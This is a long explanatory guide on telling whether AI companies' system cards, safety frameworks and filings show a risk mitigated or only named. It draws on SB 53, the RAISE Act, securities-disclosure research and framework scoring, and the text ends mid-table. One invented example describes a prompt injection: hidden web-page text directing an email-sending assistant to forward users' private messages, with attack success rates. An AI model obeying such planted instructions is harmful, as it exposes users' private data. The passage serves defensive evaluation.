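# How to tell whether an AI company's safety document shows a risk is mitigated or only names it

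## The documents and what it means for a risk to be mitigated

Companies that build large AI models publish documents that list dangers the models could pose, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and describe what the company does about each. Some of these descriptions show that the company has reduced the danger, while others show only that the company knows about it. They can look similar because a company can write at length and in good faith about a problem it has done little to fix. To tell them apart, readers have to examine each risk separately, and it helps to know first what kind of document they are reading.

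### Four kinds of document

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a company publishes on an AI model when it releases it. It covers the tests the company ran, the dangers it looked for and the safeguards it put in place. A safeguard is any measure a company takes to make a harm less likely or less severe. Customers, researchers and regulators read the card, and the company uses it to argue that the model was fit to release.

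A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It usually sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that are supposed to trigger a safeguard or a decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best known. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only seven plan to test models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do. Researchers have also scored twelve frameworks for quality, but even an excellent framework is a promise about models in general, so it cannot show that a safeguard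 works on a particular model.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a company argues how large the catastrophic risk from its models is at a given date. Anthropic's February 2026 report, updated in May, is an example. Samadi (2026) points out in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that such reports cover systems used only by the company's own staff as well as released ones. A system card tied to a release can miss the internal systems.

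The securities filing is unlike the other documents. A company that sells shares to the American public must give investors a list of risk factors, which are warnings about things that could harm the company. Anthropic's share prospectus contains such a list. Lawyers write these warnings to prepare for lawsuits, since a company that warned its investors of a danger has a stronger defense if the danger comes about. A risk factor therefore doesn't need to mention a safeguard. It also concerns harm to the company, which may be quite different from harm to the public.

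### What the law requires

Until recently, all the safety documents were voluntary. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed that for the largest American developers. It applies in full to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, all of which can go in the system card. They must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million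 per violation.

These duties are narrower than they sound. "Catastrophic" here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that gives one teenager dangerous advice is not covered. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" applying safeguards, but the statute sets no minimum standard for those safeguards. The ban on false statements probably also constrains companies most when they make specific claims, because a statement like "we take this risk seriously" is hard to prove false.

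A company can also choose which of its promises are legally enforceable. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed framework for complying with SB 53 just before the law took effect. It had risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and the Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Anyone relying on a promise to be legally enforceable should check which of the company's documents contains it.

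The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has most of the same wording as California's law, but is somewhat stricter in requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. The act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November 2026, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. A week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

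In Europe the binding duties sit in the EU's AI Act. European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet them. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office before putting it on the market. The contents of that report are close to what a sceptical reader would ask for:

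- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do
- a description of every safeguard, with its limitations
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold

But the report goes to a regulator. A reader of the public system card cannot assume that it contains the same material.

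None of these regimes requires a company to prove to an outsider, before release, that its safeguards work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law as an approach that leaves companies to design their own risk management and lets government bodies check the results. The checking is less developed. California has passed two laws on AI auditors, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that neither requires developers to have an audit. Recommendations the state published on 18 November 2026 would change this if adopted. According to the press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use.

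### Inherent risk, safeguards and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains with them in place. To show that it has mitigated a risk, a company has to show that the residual risk is lower than the inherent risk, and a figure for only one of them is not enough. If testers found that a protected model gave dangerous help in 2% of attempts, the safeguard may have reduced the rate a lot or not at all, depending on how often the unprotected model would have given such help.

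A rough formula shows what the gap depends on:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

Coverage is the share of uses to which the company applies the safeguard, and effectiveness is the share of harm the safeguard prevents in those uses. If either is zero, the residual risk equals the inherent risk, even if the other is high. The formula also understates the residual risk because it treats misuse as evenly spread, whereas an attacker who finds an unguarded route will use it on purpose.

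Reducing a risk is one of several ordinary ways to handle it. A company can also avoid the risk, for instance by holding the model back or leaving out a feature. It can transfer the risk through insurance or through terms of service that make customers liable. Or it can accept the risk, which means going ahead while knowing that the harm may happen. Transfer deserves some suspicion in a safety document because it changes who pays for the harm and may leave the harm just as likely. For example, a contract that makes a hospital liable for leaked medical records doesn't make the patients any safer.

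### Five questions and five verdicts

For any one risk, a reader can put these questions to the document:

1. Does the company identify a particular safeguard? "A classifier that blocks requests for malware" counts. "Robust protections" does not.
2. Is the company obliged to apply it? A commitment in a safety framework counts for more than a description of current practice, which the company can drop without telling anyone.
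3. Is there evidence that it works? This means a test result or a record from real use, preferably with a figure for the model without the safeguard.
4. Is it in force wherever the risk arises? The model may be available through an app, through other companies' products and to the developer's own staff, and the safeguard may cover only one of these.
5. Has an outsider confirmed this? An outsider is a body that the company does not run, and it has to have checked the safeguard in question, which is more than being thanked in the acknowledgements.

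The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Mitigated on the evidence shown | The answer to each of the first four questions is yes. The reader notes separately whether an outsider has confirmed it. |
| Partly mitigated | A particular safeguard is in force somewhere and there is some evidence that it works, but it is optional, has gaps in coverage or rests on thin tests. |
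| Named only | The company describes the risk but identifies no particular safeguard, gives no evidence that the safeguard works, or has yet to switch it on anywhere. |
| Accepted | The company states that it will go ahead with the risk as it is, and shows no safeguard that reduces it. |
| Ruled out | The company argues that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, and shows the tests behind that conclusion. |

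A risk that has been ruled out needs no safeguard, so the third and fifth questions apply to the capability test instead. If a company says its model is too weak to be dangerous but has no test to support this, the risk is "named only". If a company reduces a risk and accepts what remains, the verdict still depends on the evidence for the reduction.

"Named only" describes what a document shows, not how large the risk is. The risk may be trivial, or the company may have an excellent safeguard that it has good reason to keep secret. SB 53 allows companies to redact details that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, provided they describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. Likewise, "mitigated" does not mean that the remaining risk is small, because cutting an enormous risk by nine tenths can still leave a large one.

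The questions and verdicts are a working tool made for this reference and have no official standing. The closest published method is Samadi's June 2026 proposal, which scores a safety claim from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories and reports confidence in the evidence separately. Its heaviest category, safeguards and residual risk, is worth 18 of 100 points, so a claim that scores 0 there could still total 82. For that reason, a single verdict on each risk suits the narrower purpose of this reference.

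### One risk described three ways

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads web pages and sends email for its users. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page telling the assistant to forward the user's private messages. The company, the passages and all the figures below are invented. Here is one way the system card might deal with this:

> Malicious instructions in outside content are an emerging challenge for the whole industry. We take this threat extremely seriously and have invested in multiple layers of defence, which we continue to strengthen.

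This is named only. The danger is real and the description of it is accurate, but the passage contains no safeguard that anyone could look for, so the other four questions have nothing to apply to. Now a second version:

> A classifier scans each web page before the assistant reads it. In 2,000 test attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 31% to 4%. The classifier is running in our consumer app, and we plan to extend it to business customers.

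This passage is much better, because it names a particular safeguard and gives test results from before and after it was added. But business customers do not have the safeguard yet, and nothing obliges the company to keep it on, so the risk is partly mitigated. The optimistic last sentence understates the gap in coverage. If the consumer app accounts for 60% of use and attacks are spread evenly across all use, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 4% plus 0.4 × 31%, or about 15%. That is about half the original rate, but well above 4%. The passage does not give the consumer app's share of use, so a reader could not calculate the overall rate.

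> Our safety framework requires the classifier in every product where the assistant can both read outside content and send messages. It has been running in all of them since 3 March, and customers cannot turn it off. In 2,000 attacks by testers who knew how it works, the success rate fell from 31% to 4%. An independent laboratory ran its own attacks and measured a 6% success rate; we link to its report.

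This third version qualifies as "mitigated on the evidence shown", with outside confirmation, but that doesn't guarantee safety. At a success rate of 4%, an attacker who can try 25 times should expect to get through about once. Readers of the first passage also have no way to know whether that company runs the same classifier, and it might, in which case its users are equally well protected.

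## What research on company filings says about generic risk warnings

The invented passage about "an emerging challenge for the whole industry" could have come from almost any AI company. Wording like that is boilerplate, which is standard text that isn't specific to the company publishing it. Accounting and law scholars have studied boilerplate for about two decades in the risk factors that American public companies list for investors. They have measured how vague the lists are, asked who benefits from the vagueness, and checked whether investors learn anything from them.

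### Why the lists grew long and vague

American companies publish these warnings for two legal reasons. One is to protect themselves from lawsuits over their forecasts. Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 because it worried that the threat of lawsuits was discouraging managers from sharing forecasts. Suppose a company predicts that its sales will grow by a fifth, but they shrink, the share price falls and shareholders sue over the prediction. The act's "safe harbor" gives the company a defence if it accompanied the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could upset it. In that case, judges typically dismiss the claim early, without looking into what the managers knew. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) explains that courts also let a company keep its warnings in its regular filings and refer to them in press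 releases and investor calls, so one list can protect many forecasts.

The other reason is that in 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began requiring most public companies to include a risk-factor section, Item 1A, in their annual reports. The current rule calls for the "material factors" that make an investment risky and discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes*. Paul Atkins, a commissioner in 2005 and now the SEC's chair, recalled in February 2026 that the regulators had expected "two or three pages" and blamed the growth since then on fear of lawsuits, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis*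 (2023) reported that large companies were listing almost 32 risks each on average by 2023.

Companies have good reason to list many risks, because the way judges and regulators behave means that leaving one out could lose a case, while adding one is unlikely to hurt. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, read 409 court opinions on whether a company's warnings were good enough for the safe harbor. Judges who ruled against the company most often said it had left out an important risk. Among the rulings for the company, 30 cited the length or number of its warnings, and one judge noted with approval that Motorola's ran to more than eight pages. In 200 letters criticising companies' risk factors, SEC staff asked for an extra risk 57 times and for the removal of one only 7 times.

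Nelson and Pritchard compared 181 companies that were likely targets for shareholder lawsuits with 112 that were not. The median company in the first group wrote 265 words of warnings in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median in the second group stayed below 600 words until the SEC's rule took effect in 2005, then jumped. Companies wrote more when their risk of being sued went up, but did not cut anything when it went down. So some warnings in a long list may remain from a time when the company was more likely to be sued.

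Companies can also benefit from writing vaguely, though the evidence for this is easy to overstate. "Boilerplate" can mean writing without names and numbers, or using the same phrases as everyone else in the industry. Cazier and his co-authors measured the two separately and found only a weak correlation between them (0.22). To measure shared phrasing, they looked for three-word phrases that recurred across an industry's filings and marked the sentences that relied on them. On average, those sentences made up about 55% of the words in a risk-factor section.

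Cazier and colleagues then examined 144 lawsuits. Judges were less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate if the warnings were vague. Moving from a fairly specific text to a fairly vague one (from the first quartile to the third) lowered the chance of an adverse ruling by 13.7%. Moving from the first to the third quartile in length lowered it by 7.6%. Standard industry phrases made no significant difference to judges, but SEC staff seemed slightly less likely to criticise companies that wrote like their peers. That effect was about 0.5% across more than 33,000 annual filings, and the researchers call it modest.

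These are correlations, and the paper acknowledges that the vaguer warnings may have been better in some unmeasured way. The lawsuit sample also leaves out companies that nobody sued. Still, the results show no sign that companies gain anything in court by following the official guidance, which asks for short, specific warnings. This may be because a vague warning covers more of the things that might go wrong. "We may lose important customers", for example, protects a company whichever customer leaves.

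### Why safeguards are mostly missing

Securities filings may not describe a company's safeguards, even though investors would presumably like to know about them. For most of the period these studies cover, the disclosure rule required companies to explain how each risk affected them but let them choose whether to say what they were doing about it.

SEC staff are less neutral than the rule. In the 200 letters, they asked companies 40 times to remove "qualifying language" from their risk factors. That phrase may cover ordinary hedging as well as descriptions of safeguards, and a request in a letter is not a general ban. JD Supra's legal drafting guide, *Drafting Risk Factors in a New AI Era*, tells companies to avoid mitigating language because "but we're fine" disclaimers can weaken their legal protection. A warning protects the company only if it actually warned people, and describing excellent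 defences makes the danger sound smaller.

Some courts also treat risk factor sections purely as warnings to investors about harm that may come. Bloomberg Law's *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* quotes a federal appeals court that called them "inherently prospective in nature". A risk factor that mentions no safeguard is therefore weak evidence that the company lacks one, because a competent securities lawyer would write it that way in either case.

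The most direct count of safeguards in risk factors comes from *The Corporate Risk Factor Disclosure Landscape* (2016), a study by the accounting firm Ernst & Young for the IRRC Institute, which sponsored research for investors. Jon Lukomnik, the institute's director, sent it to the SEC. The researchers took the five largest American companies in each of ten sectors and went through all 1,100 of their risk factors. They found that:

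- 91% described how the risk could affect the company
- 35% contained specific details, such as a named product or a percentage
- 20% mentioned any effort to manage or reduce the risk

The share of risk factors that would help a reader judge a safeguard must be lower than the 20%, though the study gives no figure for it. The study counted even a mention of hedging or of a training policy as mitigation, and the researchers found that mitigation text was often only a couple of words or a sentence long.

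Cybersecurity was the main exception. In every sector, at least half of the risk factors about security breaches mentioned some form of protection, and the better ones referred to encryption, backup systems or network monitoring. Ernst & Young put this down to recent pressure from investors and policymakers. But mentioning encryption answers only the first of the five questions, whether there is a particular safeguard. The reader still doesn't know whether it works or which systems it protects. Some of the percentages are also based on very few cases. Energy scored 100%, but only one of the five energy companies listed a cybersecurity risk.

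The study covers only very large companies in early 2015, and only the risk-factor sections of their annual reports. A company might describe its safeguards elsewhere in the same report, so the 20% figure is little evidence of how well any particular company was protected.

In comments to the SEC in 2026, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how each one is exposed and what its contingency plans are. The US Chamber of Commerce instead asked for a safe harbor that would give companies more legal protection for events that would affect most companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Atkins has suggested a similar safe harbor, along with a shared list of generic hazards that companies could refer to instead of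 repeating. The list might make the remaining text more informative, but it would not require companies to describe their safeguards.

### Measuring how specific a warning is

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, turned the complaint about vague warnings into a number:

specificity = specific named items ÷ total words

The researchers' software counts seven kinds of item: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. It would count "Microsoft" but not "a supplier". They scored the risk-factor sections of 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 and found an average of 0.054, or about five items per 100 words. To check the scores against human judgement, they asked accounting students to rate 95 of the sections. The correlation between the students' ratings and the software's scores was 0.51, which is respectable for such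 a crude measure, but the two can still differ considerably on individual texts.

The calculation is easy to do by hand. Here are two invented 40-word passages about criminals who use an AI model to write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money.

> **Passage A.** In March 2026, criminals in Brazil and Poland used our model to write phishing emails to customers of Banco Sereno. Losses reached $2.3 million, and the bank recovered only 15%. Similar misuse could happen again and harm our reputation.

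> **Passage B.** A filter checks every request and blocks any for phishing emails. Customers cannot turn it off. In tests the filter stopped nearly all such requests, while the same model without it wrote almost every email we asked for.

Passage A has six items: March 2026, Brazil, Poland, Banco Sereno, $2.3 million and 15%. Its specificity is 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15, nearly three times the average that Hope and his co-authors found. Passage B has none, so its specificity is 0 ÷ 40 = 0. (The researchers left out filler words in their main analysis, so their software would score Passage A a little higher.)

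Yet only Passage B describes a safeguard. All of Passage A's detail is about the harm, and a reader cannot tell whether the company did anything afterwards, so the verdict is "named only". Passage B describes a filter that customers cannot avoid and compares the model with and without it. Its verdict would be "partly mitigated", because the test results are limited and the company is not obliged to keep the filter. Replacing "nearly all" with "96% of" would make the passage much more useful, but would raise its specificity only to 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025, which is still less than half the average.

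A company filing can describe a risk in specific detail without saying how the company mitigates it. Hope and colleagues reprint the 2007 risk factors of Williams Controls, which made parts for heavy trucks, as an example of highly specific text. One paragraph warns that the company depends on a few customers. It names five of them, including Volvo and Caterpillar, and gives each one's share of sales for three years. A hand count finds 23 specific items in 90 words, a specificity of about 0.26. The paragraph then warns that losing a significant customer would hurt revenue, but it doesn't mention long-term contracts or a search for new buyers.

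The paper's example of a vague text comes from the 2010 filing of Tennant, a maker of cleaning equipment. It explains, without names or numbers, that the company relies on patents, trademarks and contracts to protect its inventions. Those are safeguards, though ordinary ones. A specificity score can't distinguish a risk that has safeguards from one that is only named, because it was designed to reflect the size of a risk. Investors in Williams Controls need to know that Volvo accounts for 17% of its sales, but a score for that kind of detail shouldn't be used to measure how well a company controls a risk.

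### Whether investors learn anything from the warnings

Risk-factor sections contain some useful information about the companies that write them, contrary to the strongest sceptics' view that nobody should read them. Campbell and colleagues (2014), whose work Nelson and Pritchard summarise, counted words and risk-related keywords in these sections from 2005 to 2008. Companies with longer sections went on to have more volatile share prices, and prices that swung more with the market as a whole. The subjects also fitted the companies. Firms with heavy debts, for example, wrote more about debt. These patterns should not have appeared if all the companies had been copying out the same list.

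Hope and his co-authors found that specific details mattered too. Companies with more specific warnings had bigger share price movements, up or down, in the three days around the release of their annual reports, which suggests that investors had learned something. To test whether companies that wrote specific warnings were simply unusual, the researchers compared specificity scores from reports filed in 2006 with price movements in 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory. The link disappeared, as it should if investors were reacting to the warnings themselves.

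The effect is small, though. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity was associated with an extra price movement of 0.08 percentage points, when the average movement was about 4%. The researchers also studied 627 valuations by analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who have to give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share. A wide gap between the two should mean the share is hard to predict, but this held only for companies with highly specific risk factors, which is consistent with analysts using the details. This result comes from one bank and compares the most and least specific fifths of companies.

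The sceptics also have decent evidence. Cazier and his co-authors marked sentences containing more than half of the words in the average section as standardised, though a sentence could count as standardised with only a tenth of its three-word phrases in common use. They cite earlier research that found companies copying one another's disclosures on a large scale, helped by templates from big audit firms, and a study showing that the market's response to unexpected risk factors had weakened in recent years. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that nearly a third of large companies used a "general risk factors" heading in each of four successive years, against the SEC's advice.

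Nelson and Pritchard's results help reconcile the two sides. While the warnings were voluntary, those from companies likely to face lawsuits gave investors more information about future share-price risk than those from other companies. After the SEC made the warnings mandatory, the researchers found no significant difference. How informative a warning is seems to depend on why the company wrote it.

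The informative reading seems right that risk factors contain some information about how exposed a company is, but these studies tested only exposure. Companies that wrote more about their risks tended to have more trouble later. None of the researchers checked whether companies that described a safeguard went on to suffer less of the relevant harm. They would have had little to work with, because only a fifth of risk factors mentioned safeguards, often in a few words. For a reader who wants to know whether a company has reduced a risk, the sceptics are closer to the truth.

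### What carries over to AI safety documents

A long and detailed account of a danger is no evidence that the company controls it. This matters for system cards because they are full of numbers. If a card reports that a model solved 62% of a set of hacking exercises, that is a precise and useful fact about the danger, not about the company's control of it. Twenty such results would give a card a high specificity score without showing what stops a customer from using those abilities.

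Companies, however, have nearly the opposite incentives when they write system cards. In a securities filing, a company protects itself by emphasizing its risks, so it tends to leave out safeguards that exist. In a system card, it is arguing that the model was fit to release, so it gains by appearing in control and is more likely to overstate the safeguards it mentions. A missing safeguard therefore means more in a card than in a filing, because the company had every reason to include it. A reader who finds a risk in Anthropic's share prospectus with no safeguard described should check the company's system cards before deciding whether the risk is mitigated.

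The legal pressure on safety documents is also weaker. Shareholders can bring an expensive class action over a misleading forecast, but under SB 53 only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which has a low cap for companies of this size. AI companies therefore have less reason to list every conceivable danger and less to fear from exaggerating a safeguard. But if vague warnings do better in court, companies that face a ban on false statements may well conclude that vague descriptions of safeguards are safer than precise ones.

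Accounting researchers can use share-price movements as a rough check on whether a filing contained any news, but readers of safety documents can't do the same with a system card. The card usually comes out on the same day as the model, so if the developer's shares moved, the cause could be the product, its price or a rival's announcement.

Hope and his co-authors also found that companies with high research spending, which have more to lose from informing competitors, wrote less specific risk factors. Specificity was linked to price movements and trading only among companies with no research spending, although the difference between companies with and without such spending was statistically clear only for trading. AI developers spend enormous sums on research, so the first finding would lead us to expect some vagueness about their safeguards even if the safeguards were good. This is another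 reason to treat "named only" as a judgment about the document, not the company.

The studies suggest a way to read a passage about any single risk:

1. Collect everything the document contains on that risk, including any text in appendices.
2. Replace the company's name with a rival's. Strike out each sentence that would be just as true of the rival.
3. Sort the remaining details into two groups, those about the danger and those about a safeguard. Include any statement that someone could check, even if it has no name or number in it.
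4. Set aside the first group and put the five questions to the second.

All six details in Passage A are in the danger group, which leaves nothing to question. Passage B has no countable details, but it makes checkable claims: the filter examines every request, customers cannot switch it off, and the model behaves differently without it. The third step therefore has to cover more than the seven kinds of item the software counts.

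Williams Controls is harder to classify because its filing lists several safeguards. The filing discloses contaminated soil and groundwater at the company's site in Portland, Oregon, and says some of the contamination had spread to neighbouring land. The company had hired environmental consultants, joined the state's voluntary clean-up programme in its 2004 financial year and set aside money for the costs. But joining a programme doesn't itself remove contamination, and the reserve only ensures that the company can pay. More than three years after the company joined, the filing gives no measurements of the soil or water from before or after that date. The risk is still "named only" because the filing contains no evidence that any of these steps had made the site cleaner.

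The name-swapping step can remove useful sentences. If several companies use the same effective filter, an honest description of it will be true of all of them, and striking it out would penalize a company for adopting good practice. A sentence that also fits a rival can stay if it identifies something the company has actually installed, such as "We encrypt all stored customer messages", but can go if it only expresses an attitude that any company would claim to have, such as "We take the security of customer messages extremely seriously".

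## Reading what a safety framework obliges the company to do

A system card can describe an excellent safeguard that the company is free to remove the next day. Whether the company has to keep the safeguard depends mainly on its safety framework. Many framework clauses sound binding but require very little, and the quickest way to see this is to examine one clause part by part.

### The six parts of an obligation

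A clause that fully binds a company contains:

1. a trigger, which is the event or test result that brings the duty into force
2. a safeguard that the company must then apply
3. a standard that the safeguard must meet, in terms someone could measure
4. a deadline, which can be a date or a stage such as "before release"
5. a decider, meaning the person or body that rules on whether the company has reached the trigger and met the standard
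6. a consequence if the safeguard falls short, such as a delayed release

A reader can mark each part as present, vague or absent. A part is present if two independent readers could agree on whether the company had complied. It is vague if the answer depends on how the company interprets its own words, as with "appropriate safeguards" or "in a timely manner". Companies often name who decides in a governance section and define the trigger in an appendix, so the reader needs to search the whole framework before marking anything absent. A duty that applies all the time, such as keeping an existing filter running, needs no trigger.

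The next step is to check whether the verb is firm. "Will" and "must" create a duty, but "may", "aim to" and "expect to" do not, however precise the rest of the sentence is. The company is obliged to apply a safeguard if the verb is firm and both the trigger and the safeguard are present. The other four parts show how much the obligation is worth.

Amazon's framework contained a typical clause when METR surveyed it in December 2025. Once evaluations show that a model has crossed one of Amazon's critical capability thresholds, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". The word "will" makes this a firm commitment, and the clause specifies what triggers it. But "appropriate" leaves the safeguards vague, and the clause includes no standard, deadline, consequence or person responsible for deciding.

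The rest of the framework fills some of these gaps. METR counts Amazon among the nine companies, out of twelve, that set conditions for halting a release, which supplies a consequence and implies a deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives Amazon good marks for setting out who decides on a release, but finds that the framework lists kinds of safeguard, such as monitoring a model's outputs, without specifying which ones apply at which level of capability. The paper gives Amazon 50% for describing in words how good its safeguards against misuse must be, and notes that Amazon commits to re-testing a model with the safeguards in place to see whether they are adequate. But Amazon sets no measurable level for them to reach. Even after searching the whole framework, a reader can tell that Amazon has to re-test the model, but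 not which safeguards it has to add or what result would be good enough.

Here is how a company could write a checkable version for one danger. The details are invented:

> If a model crosses our cyberattack threshold in testing, we will not release it until a filter for attack requests is running in every product that offers the model. The filter must stop at least 98% of outside testers' attempts to get past it. The chief security officer will decide whether the filter has passed, and will publish the test report before release. If the filter fails a later quarterly test, we will withdraw the model within seven days.

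All six parts are present. The policy may still be bad, since 98% may be too low, the testers may be weak, or a filter may be the wrong safeguard. But outsiders could argue about each of those choices and find out whether the company had done what it promised.

### Thresholds in pairs

The invented clause follows a design that many safety researchers recommend. A company pairs a measured level of risk with a measured level of safeguard. Once a model reaches that risk level, the company must achieve the safeguard level or pause development or release until it does. Stelling and colleagues, who take the design from earlier work by Campos and others, call the two measures a key risk indicator and a key control indicator. A score on a set of hacking tests could serve as the risk indicator, and the share of attacks that get past a filter as the control indicator.

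The two levels should not be arbitrary. They should follow from the company's risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Rearranging the earlier formula for residual risk shows what it takes to stay within the tolerance:

coverage × effectiveness ≥ 1 − (risk tolerance ÷ inherent risk)

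Suppose a model that passes the hacking tests would, without safeguards, create a 5% yearly chance of damage on that scale. If the company tolerates at most a 1% chance, coverage × effectiveness must be at least 1 − 1/5, or 80%. A filter that covers 90% of use must therefore prevent about 89% of the harm in that use. A filter that covers only 75% would have to prevent 107%, which is impossible, so the company must extend coverage or pause. The real requirement would be stricter because attackers look for unguarded routes. The company should also set the trigger somewhat below the dangerous level, in case a model's abilities jump between tests.

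No company has published a calculation like this, and the probabilities would be very hard to estimate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy used a rougher version of the design. The policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. By December 2025, eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey had conditions for halting development. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so there should always be a trigger ahead of them.

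### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and her co-authors did this work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Their study, revised in March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to work out what the frameworks commit companies to. They scored twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

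Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers for each criterion would score 51%. The four areas in the table count equally towards the total.

| Area | Median | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |
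| Applying and checking safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

The top score for risk analysis was lower than for any other category, mainly because companies do not say clearly how much risk they would accept. No company scored as high as 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what would count. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set its figure at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only for misuse. A company that has not decided how much risk is too much has no basis for deciding how good its safeguards need to be, so it is unsurprising that no company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard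 for its safeguards against misuse.

The researchers also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, such as whether to pause. Others promised to develop safeguards instead of naming them. This was most common for the risk of a company losing control of its own AI, where the median score for safeguards was 6%. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for models that reach its highest level of concern. A company that promises to develop a safeguard is obliged to do some work, but it could keep that promise for years without having a safeguard it can use.

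Three clauses show how the researchers assigned scores. They judged all three on whether the company describes, at least in words, how good its safeguards against misuse must be at each threshold.

- OpenAI scored 75%. It set three targets: resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), monitoring that detects harmful use, and limits on who gets access.
- Anthropic scored 50%. Its target was that attackers with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently, but it set no target for the next level up.
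- Meta scored 10%. It planned to reduce risk to "moderate levels" and did not define "moderate".

A companion criterion covers whether the same standard is stated as a number. OpenAI scored 10% on it, which brought its average for the two criteria to 43%. But the numerical criterion makes up less than 1% of the overall score (the product of the study's weights, 50% × 35% × 30% × 65% × 25%). For checking a single safeguard, the relevant clause is more useful than the totals.

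A clause can also score well without obliging the company to do anything. Google DeepMind received 75%, the top mark, for its commitment to check that safeguards keep working. Its clause said that safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which creates no duty under the six-part procedure. The researchers marked companies down for discretionary wording, but this clause still did well because it addressed the subject more explicitly than other companies' clauses did.

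This reflects the study's main limit, which the paper acknowledges. The scores measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company could earn a high mark for stating a clear threshold, even if it had set that threshold far too high. The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their commitments. The paper notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share test results. A company with strong internal practices but a thin document would score badly.

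The scores have smaller problems as well. Scoring involves judgement, and the paper gives a promise of internal audits from G42, an Emirati company, 25% in two places and 10% in another. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and the authors disclose this. Anthropic's score is for its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced with a very different version.

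### What different wordings commit a company to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains nearly the full range of wordings. The table sorts examples from strongest to weakest, all from this policy except two from other companies' 2025 frameworks.

| What the company takes on | Example | Could an outsider tell if the company broke it? |
|---|---|---|
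| A duty with a date | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" (Anthropic) | Yes, from the calendar |
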